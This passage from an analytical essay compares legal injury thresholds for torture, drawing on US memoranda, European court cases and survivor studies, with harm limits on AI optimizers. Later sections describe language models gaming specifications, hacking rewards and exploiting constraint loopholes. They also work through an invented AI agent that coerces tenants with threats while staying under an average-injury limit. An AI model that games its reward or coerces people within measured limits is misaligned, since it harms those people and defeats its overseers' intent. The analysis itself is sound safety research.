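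The same problem appears in court cases as well as in Bybee's memorandum. *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (Levin, 2004), which replaced that memorandum, describes a Florida case under a civil statute that defines mental suffering in almost the same words. Armed captors had held the plaintiffs overnight and repeatedly threatened them with death. The judge accepted that this was an ordeal but rejected the torture claims because the plaintiffs had not alleged any prolonged mental harm or physical injury. An appeals court revived the claims in 2005. In another case Levin cites, a woman alleged that Libyan officials had held her incommunicado and threatened to kill her if she tried to leave. The appeals court saw "a bent toward cruelty" but did not consider the conduct extreme enough to be torture.

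Bybee also read the list of causes as complete, because Congress had not added a catch-all phrase. Under this reading, lasting harm doesn't count if it has some other cause. An interrogator could threaten to imprison a man's brother for life, or to have his daughter taken into care, and leave him depressed for years without meeting the definition. Bybee excluded vague threats that a prisoner might be killed someday, since these were not imminent, though he accepted that a mock execution would qualify. He also set a high standard for disrupting the senses or personality, giving examples such as drug-induced dementia, a brief psychotic disorder and being pushed to the brink of suicide.

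He was probably right that the list is closed. It has no "such as" or "including", and Levin reached the same conclusion. The fault lies in using a list at all. Congress had declined to list unfair trade practices in 1914 because sellers would find ways around any list, yet in 1994 it used a list to define mental torture.

### Knowing and intending

The statute requires that the official "specifically intended" severe pain. Bybee read this to mean that pain had to be the official's "precise objective", and that knowing it was certain to follow was not enough. He borrowed the Supreme Court's example of a man who robs a bank at gunpoint and then waits for the police, because he wants to go back to prison and get treatment for alcoholism. The man takes the money knowingly, but he doesn't intend to deprive the bank of it permanently.

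By this reasoning, an interrogator who knows that his method will cause severe pain, but whose only objective is to get information, falls outside the definition. Bybee warned that a jury could infer intent from the circumstances, and very likely would if the interrogator had known what would happen, but this prediction about juries did not change the definition. According to the Office of Professional Responsibility, a lawyer assigned to revise the memorandum in 2004 told a colleague that the passage "makes you wonder whether this is just an anti-sadism statute".

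Such a statute would have the same weakness as the malice limb in *Pendergrass*, and would not restrain an optimizer.

The bank robber is a poor comparison for an interrogator because the robber's plan would have worked just as well if the bank had got its money back within the hour. An interrogator who uses pain to make someone talk needs the pain for his method to work, so he intends it as a means even if he regrets it. Levin told the investigators it was "just ridiculous" to think that hitting someone with a steel hammer was lawful if the reason was to make him talk. An intent test that covers chosen means as well as ultimate goals could apply to an optimizer, provided someone can establish which effects its plan depends on.

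Bybee's view that knowledge is not intent has had judicial support. Margolis pointed to *Pierre v. Attorney General*, a 2008 immigration case in which ten of thirteen appeals judges held that knowing pain will certainly follow is not specific intent to torture. In that case, however, the suffering was a by-product of imprisonment, not a way of getting anything from the prisoner.

Finally, Bybee wrote that an interrogator lacks the required intent if he honestly believes that his actions will not cause severe pain or prolonged mental harm. The belief does not have to be reasonable, though a jury would be more likely to accept a reasonable one. The interrogator could show good faith by surveying the professional literature, consulting experts or reviewing past experience. Under this definition, an interrogator who caused severe and lasting harm did not commit torture if he had honestly concluded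 that he would not cause it.

The Office of Professional Responsibility objected that the good-faith defense is generally limited to fraud and tax cases, and that a court might refuse to extend it to a violent crime. Bybee had also failed to mention that prosecutors can answer such a defense with evidence that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the truth. He had warned that a jury might not accept an unreasonable belief, but a CIA summary of June 2003 omitted this warning. The summary listed many ways to show good faith and stated that the belief need not be reasonable.

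Experts consulted as a precaution before an interrogation had to judge whether mental harm would last. A psychologist could truthfully predict that a prisoner would be terrified for an hour and recover within a month, and the interrogator could cite that prediction as evidence of good faith. A developer who tests an AI system only for lasting harm could, just as sincerely, collect evidence that it is safe.

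### The replacement and the inquiry

Someone leaked the memorandum to the press in June 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew it that month. Daniel Levin, the acting head of Bybee's old office, signed the replacement on December 30. Levin rejected the comparison with organ failure and denied that "severe" meant "excruciating and agonizing". He accepted that severe physical suffering could be torture even without severe pain, if it was persistent as well as intense. He disagreed that mental harm had to last for months or years, and he declined to repeat the "precise objective" test.

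He wrote that the statute makes no exception for torture with a "good reason", such as national security, and that treatment does not become lawful just because the prisoner could have avoided it by cooperating. Without the second point, an interrogator who told a prisoner to talk or suffer could blame the prisoner for what followed, because he had the option to talk.

Levin kept the closed list and the requirement that mental harm last for some time. He also thought that an official acting in good faith would probably lack the necessary intent, but only if the official had first made a reasonable investigation.

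The new wording seems to have changed very little about what interrogators were allowed to do. Levin wrote in a footnote that he had reviewed the office's earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe any of their conclusions would be different. In May 2005 his successor, Steven Bradbury, again concluded that the CIA's methods did not violate the statute. One likely reason is that the approvals did not depend mainly on the comparison with organ failure, which had caused the scandal. The classified 2002 memorandum had relied heavily on the CIA's information that its methods would cause no prolonged mental harm, and Levin's definition still required such harm.

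The Office of Professional Responsibility examined how the lawyers had reached their legal conclusions of 2002, without trying to decide whether those conclusions were correct. It found that their errors consistently favored a permissive view of the statute. It concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded his duty to give thorough, objective and candid advice.

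Margolis declined to adopt these findings in January 2010 because the investigators had not identified a known and unambiguous standard that the two men had broken. He said the decision did not endorse the two men's work, and he called the criticism of the medical-benefits argument "well founded". The decision settled only whether the department would refer them for professional discipline, not whether the definition was sound.

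### The category below torture

Article 16 of the Convention requires states to prevent other acts of "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment", but not to make them crimes. Bybee argued from this that torture must be the extreme end of a scale, and the Office of Professional Responsibility agreed that torture is an aggravated form of such treatment. A high threshold for torture mainly affects what the conduct below it is called if a court also forbids that conduct, but it determines what interrogators may do if nobody enforces the ban on it.

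In *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on five methods of disorientation and deprivation that British forces had used in combination, for hours at a time, in Northern Ireland. The court found that the methods had caused, "if not actual bodily injury, at least intense physical and mental suffering", along with acute psychiatric disturbances during interrogation. It held that the methods were inhuman and degrading but lacked the intensity and cruelty of torture. The United Kingdom still lost, because the European Convention on Human Rights also forbids inhuman and degrading treatment.

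Bybee used the case to argue that many harsh interrogation methods fall short of torture. He acknowledged that the Court had found the treatment inhuman and degrading, but he took this to mean that the criminal statute did not cover it. The investigators objected that he had left out important facts. The European Commission of Human Rights, which heard the evidence first, had unanimously found torture, and the United Kingdom had not contested that finding and had already renounced the methods.

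In 2014 the Irish government asked the Court to revise the judgment, citing archive documents that it said showed the British government had withheld information about the long-term psychiatric effects. In 2018 the Court refused by six votes to one. It was not convinced that the information would have led the judges of 1978 to find torture, since they had not said that long-term effects would be decisive. The Court based its refusal partly on the narrow rules for reopening old judgments, so the decision doesn't show how it would classify the same methods today. The men had been interrogated in 1971, so the case does show how late evidence of lasting harm can emerge.

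In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights lowered its threshold for torture. It held that French police had tortured Selmouni by beating and humiliating him over several days in custody. It added that acts it had once classified as inhuman and degrading might count as torture in future, because of "the increasingly high standard being required" in protecting human rights. Office of Professional Responsibility investigators thought Bybee should have discussed the case, which was three years old when he signed his memorandum. But doctors had recorded extensive injuries on Selmouni's body, so the judges did not have to decide how to classify coercion that leaves no mark.

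In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether threatening a suspect with pain was torture. Magnus Gäfgen had kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt, and the police believed the boy might still be alive. On the orders of the deputy police chief, an officer told Gäfgen that he would suffer considerable pain if he did not say where the boy was. Gäfgen told them within about ten minutes. He had already killed the boy, and nobody carried out the threat.

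The Court held that the threat was itself inhuman treatment, though not torture. It found that the threat must have caused Gäfgen considerable fear and mental suffering, but noted that he had not submitted medical evidence of long-term psychological effects. It also refused to make an exception for trying to save a child's life. Under the American definition, the claim would probably have failed, because a threat of severe physical pain qualifies only if it causes prolonged mental harm, and evidence of such harm was lacking.

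*Gäfgen* is the best evidence from these cases that a court can prohibit coercion without finding an injury. The precedent is narrow, however, because the police threatened a man in their custody with immediate physical violence, which the Convention would itself have forbidden. It does not establish whether threats to someone's job or reputation would also be prohibited.

Interpretation can also weaken the ban on the lower category, cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. The Office of Professional Responsibility reports that Bradbury testified to a Senate committee in 2007 about the Detainee Treatment Act, a US law against such treatment. He said the Act prohibited only methods that "shock the conscience", which depended partly on whether the government's interest justified them, and that in the CIA's program this interest was of the "highest order". On that reading, the prohibition is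 weakest when officials most want to break it, even though a harm constraint is meant to prevent officials from weighing harm against the government's interest.

### Asking for an exact line

In *Torture and Positive Law* (2005), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to defining torture precisely for interrogators. He accepts that some people have a legitimate interest in knowing exactly where a legal limit lies, such as a driver who wants to go as fast as the law allows or a taxpayer who wants to pay as little as possible. But a husband who asks how hard he can push his wife before it counts as domestic violence has no such interest, because he shouldn't be pushing her at all. For Waldron, an interrogator who wants to know how much pain he may inflict is like the husband, and if a vague rule makes him hold back, that is a reason to keep it vague.

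The usual reply is that officials need notice of what is forbidden. Under the American statute, torture carries up to twenty years in prison, and a possible death sentence if the victim dies. Levin quotes Justice Department testimony from 1990 that the Convention's definition of mental suffering was too vague to meet the constitutional requirement of due process in a criminal law. The closed list responded to that worry. Unlike the husband, interrogators also can't avoid the whole scale. Even a lawful interrogation is unpleasant, and somebody has to tell a young officer which kinds are permitted.

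The reply is persuasive about punishment, since it would be unfair to imprison someone under a rule whose meaning he could discover only at his trial. But that doesn't mean the exact line has to be at the edge of torture. A ban on threatening prisoners with violence would give much clearer notice than a ban on causing prolonged mental harm, because an officer knows whether he is making a threat but cannot know how long its effects will last.

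In 1999, the Israeli Supreme Court considered five physical methods of interrogation. As the Office of Professional Responsibility explains, the judges held that the security service had no authority to use any of them, but did not decide whether they were torture. The judges accepted that some discomfort is inevitable in questioning, but ruled out violence against a suspect's "body or spirit". Bybee nevertheless wrote that the decision was "best read" as indicating that the methods were not torture. While drafting, Yoo had asked a colleague whether any language in the opinion could support that claim, and was told "Unfortunately, no."

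The fairness argument mostly doesn't apply to an AI system, because the system doesn't face prison for misreading its rule. Its developer still needs a rule precise enough to test, but that rule can prohibit conduct well short of serious harm. The case for such a rule is stronger than it was for interrogators, because an optimizer will approach the limit whenever doing so scores highest, even without the desire to get close to it that the husband in Waldron's example must have.

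## Studies of conduct and suffering below the injury line

People who hurt prisoners have good reason to leave no evidence if somebody is checking. *Modern Torture as a Civic Marker* (Rejali, 2002) repeats an account of an officer who stopped a beating because "it will leave scars and we will get complaints from Amnesty International". Amnesty publishes allegations of abuse, which are much harder to deny when the prisoner has scars. The officer was apparently worried about that evidence rather than the prisoner's pain.

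If many officers think this way, enforcing a rule by looking for injuries will change how they hurt prisoners more than whether they do. Historians and political scientists have tested that claim. Psychiatrists and epidemiologists have studied a separate question, how much people suffer from treatment that leaves no mark.

### Watchers and unmarked methods

*Torture and Democracy* (2007), by Darius Rejali, a political scientist at Reed College, traces individual torture methods from the late nineteenth century to the aftermath of Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. According to Reed College's page for the book, Rejali concludes that dictatorships may have tortured more, but that the United States, Britain and France pioneered and exported the methods that leave no marks. He calls these methods "clean" or "stealth" torture.

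Police learned to hide coercion partly because of judges. *Democratic Elections Deter Torture, Right?* (2013), a post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, summarizes this part of Rejali's book. Between 1920 and the middle of the century, courts began to reject coerced confessions, and police who still wanted to pressure suspects needed methods that would not show. Authoritarian governments adopted such methods after the Second World War. In *Six Questions for Darius Rejali, Author of Torture and Democracy*, Rejali told Harper's Magazine that dictators allied with the United States realized that their legitimacy and foreign aid depended on looking clean. Leaders of liberal democracies, he said, fear that voters will act if they see clear outrages, "so when we watch them, they get sneaky".

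Rejali draws on a large collection of separate records. His 2002 paper uses newspaper reports, the files of human rights organizations, hospital studies of people whom police had shocked with electrical weapons, and a magazine article by a police-weapons expert who complained that hostile reporters had ruined a good product. Such records can show that something happened and sometimes why, but not how common unmarked torture was, because the best-hidden cases never reached a newspaper or a clinic.

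The timing is also ambiguous. Rejali cites a 500 percent rise in the Reuters World Service's use of the phrase "human rights" between 1982 and 1994 as a sign of growing scrutiny. But reporters who look harder will also find more unmarked cases, even if police use unmarked methods no more often than before.

The ruined product was an electric baton for controlling crowds, and its history complicates Rejali's thesis. The baton was painful but, according to the weapons expert, did little damage. Reporters compared it to a cattle prod, and the police gave it up. Rejali writes that American police now prefer wooden batons for crowds, which may work less well but are "not nearly as newsworthy". A wooden baton is surely more likely to leave a bruise. Publicity pushed the police away from a method that leaves no marks, because the public objected to the indignity of treating protesters like cattle.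 Rejali's evidence therefore supports the broader claim that people under scrutiny move toward whatever their critics overlook or tolerate, which is often but not always a method that leaves no marks.

Rejali also said in the interview that a prisoner without marks "is simply not credible" when he alleges torture. Doctors who examined two torture victims in Spain reported that life-threatening torture can leave nothing for an examination to find, even shortly afterwards. Rejali contrasts such victims with Bruce Shapiro, who survived a violent crime and is believed because people can see the long scar on his torso.

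In this history, torture that left no marks was usually just as illegal as torture that did, and marks mattered because they were proof. An injury threshold goes further by making injury part of the definition, so someone who causes no injury has no violation to conceal. Still, a gap in enforcement can have much the same effect as a gap in the rule, and a learned harm score like the one in Safe RLHF can have such gaps too.

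The shift can happen without anyone planning it or thinking about evidence, if officers drop the methods that bring complaints and teach recruits the ones that don't. Training could do something similar to an AI system by discouraging only the pressure that raises its harm score. But the officers Rejali describes already wanted to coerce people, and they knew who was watching, so his history can't show whether a given AI system would start using pressure at all.

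### Counting allegations

Rejali assembled examples, which can mislead if the author went looking for them. Conrad, Hill and Moore (2018), in *Torture and the limits of democratic institutions*, tested a related idea with data on many countries. They distinguished contested elections from powerful courts. Both are part of democracy, but they give leaders different reasons to hide torture.

They argue that governments mostly torture people whom voters find threatening, so a leader who depends on voters has little to fear from a victim's scars. A powerful court, however, protects political minorities, including people the voters dislike. Leaders who face such a court want to be able to deny the abuse, so their officials are likely to use more torture that leaves no scars.

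The data came from Amnesty International. In 2007, Conrad and Will Moore had started a project to code all of Amnesty's public documents from 1995 to 2005, recording the state agency involved, the victim and the type of abuse alleged. In OpenGlobalRights' *Quantitative data in human rights*, one of the project's founders explains that the main difficulty is that nobody can observe every violation. Any set of records is therefore a "biased undercount", and researchers go wrong when they treat allegations as a complete count of violations.

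Suppose officials in two countries each torture 200 people in a year. Amnesty learns of half the cases in one country and a tenth of those in the other, so its records show 100 cases and 20. Anyone comparing the records would conclude that the first country tortures five times as much. In general, if λ is the expected number of incidents and p is the chance that Amnesty learns of each one, the expected number of recorded allegations is

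p × λ.

Conrad and colleagues used an undercount negative binomial model. The negative binomial is a standard model for counts that vary more than they would if incidents happened independently at a steady rate. The undercount version also estimates how much goes unreported, allowing for differences between countries and years.

One study found that countries with powerful courts had higher levels of clean torture, which leaves no lasting marks, while countries with contested elections had more torture that leaves scars. The finding on elections casts some doubt on Judge Gaston's reliance on public opinion to restrain severe teachers, because public opinion restrains a government less when the public is afraid of the victim.

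The result for courts fits Rejali's account, but it may partly reflect better reporting. The records contain only the product of p and λ, so a high count can mean a lot of torture or good reporting. To separate the two, researchers have to assume which conditions affect torture and which affect reporting, and powerful courts very likely affect both. In a country where judges listen to complaints, a prisoner without marks has more reason to complain and a lawyer has more reason to write the complaint down. If the model doesn't fully account for this, some of the improvement in reporting will appear in its estimates as more torture.

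The other weakness is that a higher level of unmarked torture doesn't by itself show a shift away from scarring torture. Scarring torture would also have to fall, or at least be lower than it would have been without the courts. A comparison of countries can't show whether the officers in a particular police station changed their methods. Rejali's cases come closer to showing this, so the two kinds of evidence are more convincing together than either is alone.

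### Safeguards that reduce torture

Rejali still thinks monitoring is useful, even if abuse moves elsewhere in response. He told Harper's that stopping torture is "the easiest part" compared with undoing the damage. Stopping it requires leaders who set clear rules and punish the slightest violation, protection for whistleblowers, regular medical inspections, and fair and open trials. He says Americans stopped most police torture this way in the 1940s and 1950s, after three or four decades of it. He also finds the spread of clean torture mildly hopeful, since leaders who didn't fear the public wouldn't bother to hide it.

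Those decades overlap with the period when he says police developed the unmarked methods. Both claims can be true if the total amount of torture fell while the remaining torture became harder to see.

Carver and Handley studied prevention more systematically by comparing preventive measures with a score for how much torture took place. Petersen's *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* reports that, of the factors they studied, detention practice (what actually happens when the authorities hold someone) had the strongest negative correlation with torture. This is evidence against the view that people prevented from committing abuse in one way will always find another.

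Petersen, a physician, objects, among other things, that Carver and Handley did not analyze how the safeguards affect one another. Petersen thinks that many of them work fully only in combination. A right to see a doctor, for example, does little good if the police can hold someone where no doctor will find them. Ranking safeguards by importance could lead a government to adopt the top one and neglect the others it depends on.

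His most important point for injury thresholds is that the torture score excluded ill-treatment. If police replaced torture with treatment just short of it, the score would fall and the reform would look like a complete success. This may not have happened, but a measure that stops at the legal threshold can't distinguish officers who stopped coercing people from officers who switched to coercion below it. AI developers face the same problem if they train and evaluate a system with the same definition of harm.

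The safeguards that seem to work mostly don't depend on finding an injury. A whistleblower can report treatment even if it left no mark, and an open trial lets a prisoner say how the police got his confession. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network likewise recommends better training and independent monitoring of police, prison and intelligence officers. It advises governments to introduce both while they face no immediate threat, because democracies under stress can't be relied on to put human rights first.

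Inspection has limits even when it doesn't depend on injuries. Rejali points out that an inspector would question equipment that doesn't belong in an interrogation room, but can't object to a stun gun that police carry lawfully, and can hardly tell afterwards whether an officer misused it. The starter-interruption device in a financed car presents a similar problem because the lender can use it lawfully. An AI developer with complete logs could see how a system used such a device, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as misuse.

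### Survivors of captivity

Jay Bybee's 2002 memorandum and the European Court's 1978 judgment both ranked cruel and degrading treatment below torture. In *Torture vs other cruel, inhuman, and degrading treatment*, Başoğlu and colleagues (2007) asked whether such treatment affects people any less badly than torture does.

Researchers interviewed 279 survivors of torture from Sarajevo, Banja Luka, Rijeka and Belgrade. They found participants in Belgrade through associations of war veterans and former prisoners of war, and in the other cities through community contacts. They assessed each person for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and asked what had happened in captivity, how distressing it was and how little control the person had felt.

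Psychological manipulation, humiliation, harsh surroundings and forced positions overlapped considerably with physical torture in how distressing and uncontrollable they were. Physical torture was not significantly related to PTSD (odds ratio 1.41, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 2.25) or depression (odds ratio 1.41, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.78). The traumatic effect seemed to depend on how distressing and uncontrollable the experience had been, regardless of whether it was physical.

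The best single estimate is that physical torture made PTSD somewhat more likely, although the two were "not significantly related". The odds ratio was 1.41, where 1 would mean no difference. In a group in which half the people would have PTSD anyway, that ratio would raise the share to about 59%. The lower end of the interval would reduce it to 47%, and the upper end would raise it to 69%. "Not significantly related" therefore does not mean "makes no difference", because the data are compatible both with no effect and with physical torture adding PTSD in nearly one person in five in such a group.

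To show that two kinds of treatment are about equally harmful, researchers must decide in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. An interval that reaches 2.25 would fail this test under any sensible margin. A larger sample might have narrowed the interval.

Another difficulty is that everyone in the sample had survived torture. The effects of physical and nonphysical treatment are easier to separate when many people have experienced only one of them, but such people are rare among wartime captives. The ratings also came from memory. A man who still has nightmares years later may remember his captivity as more distressing and less controllable than he would if he had recovered, so his illness could be affecting his ratings as well as resulting from the experiences he rated.

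Metin Başoğlu published a follow-up study of 432 survivors in 2009. According to Medical Xpress' *Cruel and inhuman treatment causes more mental damage than physical torture* (2009), 230 came from the former Yugoslavia and 202 had been detained in Turkey after the military coup of the early 1980s. They had experienced 21 stressful events on average, and they rated 46 forms of ill-treatment for distress on a scale from 0 to 4. People who found the cruel and degrading treatment more distressing also rated their whole experience as worse, but their ratings of the physical torture were unrelated to their overall rating. PTSD was associated with degrading treatment and sexual abuse, but not with physical torture.

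This finding is stronger than the earlier one because it includes a positive association for degrading treatment as well as the lack of one for physical torture. The headline is still too strong, since a survey done years afterwards can't establish causation. The categories also don't match the distinction between marked and unmarked methods. Başoğlu classed some methods as physical that Rejali lists as clean, and Başoğlu's degrading treatments include deprivation of food and medical care, which can damage the body. Some of the Yugoslav survivors may also have taken part in both studies.

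Başoğlu wants to abolish the legal distinction between torture and degrading treatment. His data support his position on severity and are strong evidence against assuming that treatment is mild because it isn't physical. They don't settle whether the law should drop the distinction, because legal definitions include elements other than severity, such as the closed list of causes in the American statute.

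PTSD is itself an injury, and Bybee gave it as an example of prolonged mental harm. The surveys therefore show that a threshold based on tissue damage misses serious harm that a psychiatric threshold would catch. They provide much less evidence about people who were terrified, gave in and recovered, because they count those people as healthy.

Coercion may do less harm, on the measure Başoğlu used, than senseless cruelty does. If lack of control traumatizes people, someone who threatens a prisoner and reliably stops once he obeys leaves him a little control, and may do less lasting damage than someone who hurts him at random. Neither survey tested this. If it is true, an AI system that had to avoid causing PTSD would have reason to make its threats clear and stop reliably once people obeyed, but the people it threatened would still have to obey.

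The surveys are also a poor guide to how much an AI system could make people suffer. The risk of PTSD was 2.8 times as high for captives in war as for people detained by their own state, and captivity by an enemy was a stronger risk factor than torture. Başoğlu suggests that people in war had more reason to fear for their lives. A borrower whose car won't start has lost control of something important, but she is not at the mercy of an armed enemy, so these figures don't apply to her.

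### Smacking and exam results

Gaston assumed in 1837 that temporary pain doesn't affect a child's future welfare. Researchers at University College London tested something close to this in *Physical punishment and child outcomes in the UK* (Heilmann, Kelly and colleagues, June 2026). They used the Millennium Cohort Study, which has followed about 19,000 children born in the UK between 2000 and 2002. When the child was three, five and seven, interviewers asked the main caregiver, nearly always the mother, how often she smacked the child for being naughty. In one of the analyses, 23% of mothers never reported smacking and 36% reported it at all three ages.

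The researchers linked these answers to the exam results of 7,559 pupils at state schools in England. Pupils there take GCSE exams at about sixteen, and a common benchmark is five passes at grade C or above, including English and math.

| Ages at which the mother reported smacking | Missed the benchmark, unadjusted | Missed the benchmark, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 42.3% |
| One | 41.2% | 40.9% |
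| Two | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| All three | 49.0% | 48.0% |

The adjusted figures allow for differences in household income, the mother's education, mental health and warmth, and the child's special educational needs, among other things. The remaining gap between "none" and "all three" is 5.7 percentage points, a little under half the gap between boys and girls. If smacking caused all of it, about one in eighteen of the children smacked at all three ages would miss the benchmark because of it. Children whose mothers reported smacking at only one age did no worse than those whose mothers never reported it.

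Smacking may not have caused the gap that remains. The adjustments removed over 40% of the original ten points, and adjusting for unmeasured factors might remove more. The most obvious alternative explanation is the child's behavior. A boy who is hard to manage at five may get smacked more and also do badly at school, even if the smacking has no effect on him. Heilmann and colleagues deliberately did not adjust the exam figures for behavior because they suspect that smacking makes behavior worse, which in turn lowers grades. If so, the adjustment would hide part of smacking's effect.

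That is a reasonable choice, but it leaves the exam figures unable to rule out the opposite explanation. The researchers found some evidence for that explanation in their own analysis of younger children, because more behavior problems at three predicted more smacking at five among girls. When they looked only at children with complete data, the influence ran both ways. They concede in their summary that the analyses can't establish causation, but they also state that reverse causality does not explain the results, which is too strong a claim for the exam results.

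The other results are mixed. Smacking had no significant link with test results at eleven in the main analysis, or with numeracy at seven after adjustment. Children whose mothers reported smacking at all three ages scored slightly lower in reading at seven, by 1.6 points on a test with a standard deviation of 18. At fourteen, children whose mothers had ever reported smacking had 33% higher odds of admitting to bullying, hitting or similar behavior toward others. By seventeen that association had almost disappeared, though it remained stronger for children whose mothers had reported smacking at all three ages.

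Every significant result pointed toward harm. The researchers say they want physical punishment banned, and they registered their analysis plans in advance to guard against bias. An earlier review by Heilmann and others found that physical punishment predicted worsening behavior in quasi-experimental studies, which approximate an experiment by comparing similar children. Gaston's assumption looks doubtful on this evidence. It is still uncertain how much damage a moderate smack does. The mothers' answers can't settle this, because a "yes" could mean rare or daily smacking, and nobody recorded whether it left a mark.

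Even if the whole effect is real, no judge or doctor could see it in an individual child. Nearly half the children in each group missed the benchmark, so a girl who fails her exams at sixteen can't show that she would have passed if her mother had never smacked her. The harm is visible only across thousands of records, many years later. A filter that checks an AI system's actions one at a time could not detect such harm either, although a developer who followed many users for long enough might.

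Interviewers also did not ask whether the child obeyed, which was the purpose of the punishment, so the study doesn't show how often smacking worked as coercion. Nor does it show what it was like to live with the threat of being smacked. *Physical punishment of children* (2026), an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, notes that few researchers have asked children about their experiences. Those who have asked report that children experienced physical pain, emotional distress and confusion, which may not show up in a diagnosis or an exam grade.

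## Why an optimizer can coerce within an injury limit

Police officers who switched to methods that leave no marks already intended to coerce people. An optimizer can end up coercing people without any such intention, because coercion happens to be the best move its rules allow. Write U(a) for the score that an action a earns, H(a) for the injury that the designers measure, and L for the most injury they allow. The optimizer picks the action a that will

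maximize U(a), subject to H(a) ≤ L.

Suppose that some actions coerce people more than others, that coercion raises U because frightened people comply, and that H doesn't measure coercion. If a slightly more coercive version of an action scores higher on U and stays within the limit L, the system picks that version instead. The same is true of each more coercive version, until further coercion would no longer raise U or would push measured injury above L. The limit therefore restrains coercion only if the coercion also causes measured injury.

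In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result of this kind. They model a robot that changes a world with several attributes people care about, but its objective includes only some of them. Resources are scarce, so the robot can't raise every attribute at once. If it settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower a missing attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective. In their example, the designers of a content recommender care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two they put in the objective, total utility eventually falls below where it started.

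Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a neglected attribute at its minimum isn't always a disaster. They also prove that people can end up worse off without limit, but only if some neglected attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains. A person can only be so frightened, so the more modest result, that neglected attributes fall to their minimum, is the relevant one for coercion.

### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

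Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the designers' real goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the measure that the system optimizes and ξ is the gap between the two. Ordinarily a high M is good evidence of a high G, but a search for the highest M also turns up the cases with the most extreme gaps. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as extreme gaps become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, the correlation between M and G under strong optimization first fades, which makes further optimization useless, and then turns negative, which makes it damaging.

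An injury limit is a proxy too. The FTC's assumption that unscrupulous conduct also injures people may hold for a random sample of human conduct, but an optimizer picks the highest-scoring actions from those with little measured injury. If mistreatment raises the score, many of the actions it picks will be mistreatment that causes no injury.

Researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking, when a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward itself from gaps in the constraints around it, and notes that the two overlap. Coercion under an injury limit can involve both, since the reward may count agreement given out of fear the same as willing agreement, and the limit may not cover fear. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses the label "constraint-loophole" for an agent that satisfies the letter of a specification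 but violates its intent.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models eight kinds of task with an unintended way to score well. For example, a sales agent just short of its quota could log an invalid sale, and a customer service agent could send its rating link less often to angry customers. Every model they tested gamed most of the tasks at least some of the time. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason. The trained versions gamed the tasks 32% to 170% more often. Part of this increase comes from greater competence, because some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

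Çağatan (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave models simple tasks with a visible reward and a hidden safety goal. The models did well on the reward and worse on the hidden goal, and further training on the reward widened the difference. Neither study tested coercion or an injury limit, but they make it hard to argue that language models exploit a gap only when asked.

### An invented example: moving tenants

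A housing provider that wants to empty a building might use an AI agent to negotiate with the tenants and score it on how many agree to move. Carroll and colleagues explain that a system has an incentive to influence people when it can raise its score by changing their behavior. The provider can't remove that incentive, because influencing tenants is the agent's job.

Let the agent threaten each tenant with an injury of severity s, on a scale where the limit is 1. A tenant gives in with probability s/(s + k), where k describes how hard tenants are to frighten. At s = k, half of them give in. The agent carries out the threat only on those who refuse, who make up a share k/(s + k) of the tenants. The expected injury per tenant is therefore

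s × k/(s + k) = sk/(s + k).

This rises with s but never reaches k. With k = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Severity of the threat | Tenants who agree | Expected injury per tenant (limit: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 8 | 94% | 0.47 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.495 |

No threat, however severe, breaks the limit, because more people comply with a more frightening threat, which leaves fewer to injure. In a building with 1,000 tenants, a threat of severity 8 would injure about 59 of them, each at eight times the limit, but the average injury across all tenants would still be less than half the limit.

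The limit wouldn't even discourage the agent during training. Developers often enforce a limit on average cost with a penalty. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the usual form, in which the system maximizes J_R − λ(J_C − d), where J_R is the average score, J_C the average cost and d the limit. Training raises λ, the weight of the penalty, when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. In the housing example the cost is always below the limit, so λ falls to zero and the agent trains as if it had no limit.

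These results depend on the numbers and on the formula. If tenants are harder to frighten and k is 2, a threat of severity 2 reaches the limit, and half the tenants agree. Whenever k is larger than L, the agent can get at most a share L/k of the tenants to agree. So the limit restrains the agent only when tenants are stubborn, and it doesn't protect timid tenants, who probably need more protection.

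The formula also assumes that everyone gives in to a severe enough threat. If 5% of tenants would refuse any threat, then with k = 0.5 the expected injury would reach the limit at a severity of about 11. This would restrain the optimizer, but only weakly, since 91% of the tenants would agree at that severity.

### Repairing the limit

One fix is to limit the worst injury to any individual instead of the average injury. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for safe answers offsetting unsafe ones in an average. They started one experiment with a language model whose average harm score was within the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. More training to keep the average within the limit didn't make the model safer, but penalizing each unsafe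 answer did.

A stricter cap can reduce performance. In a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 25, Tetteh and Fleming found that one standard algorithm kept the average cost to 19, while the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139. Under stronger constraints, performance collapsed before the worst runs came within the limit. In simulated running tasks, however, they could control the worst runs and keep good performance. They suggest that this works when the system can reliably produce runs that are both safe and high-scoring. A housing provider with attractive flats to offer would be in that position. If the provider had nothing to offer, a strict cap might leave its agent with very few agreements.

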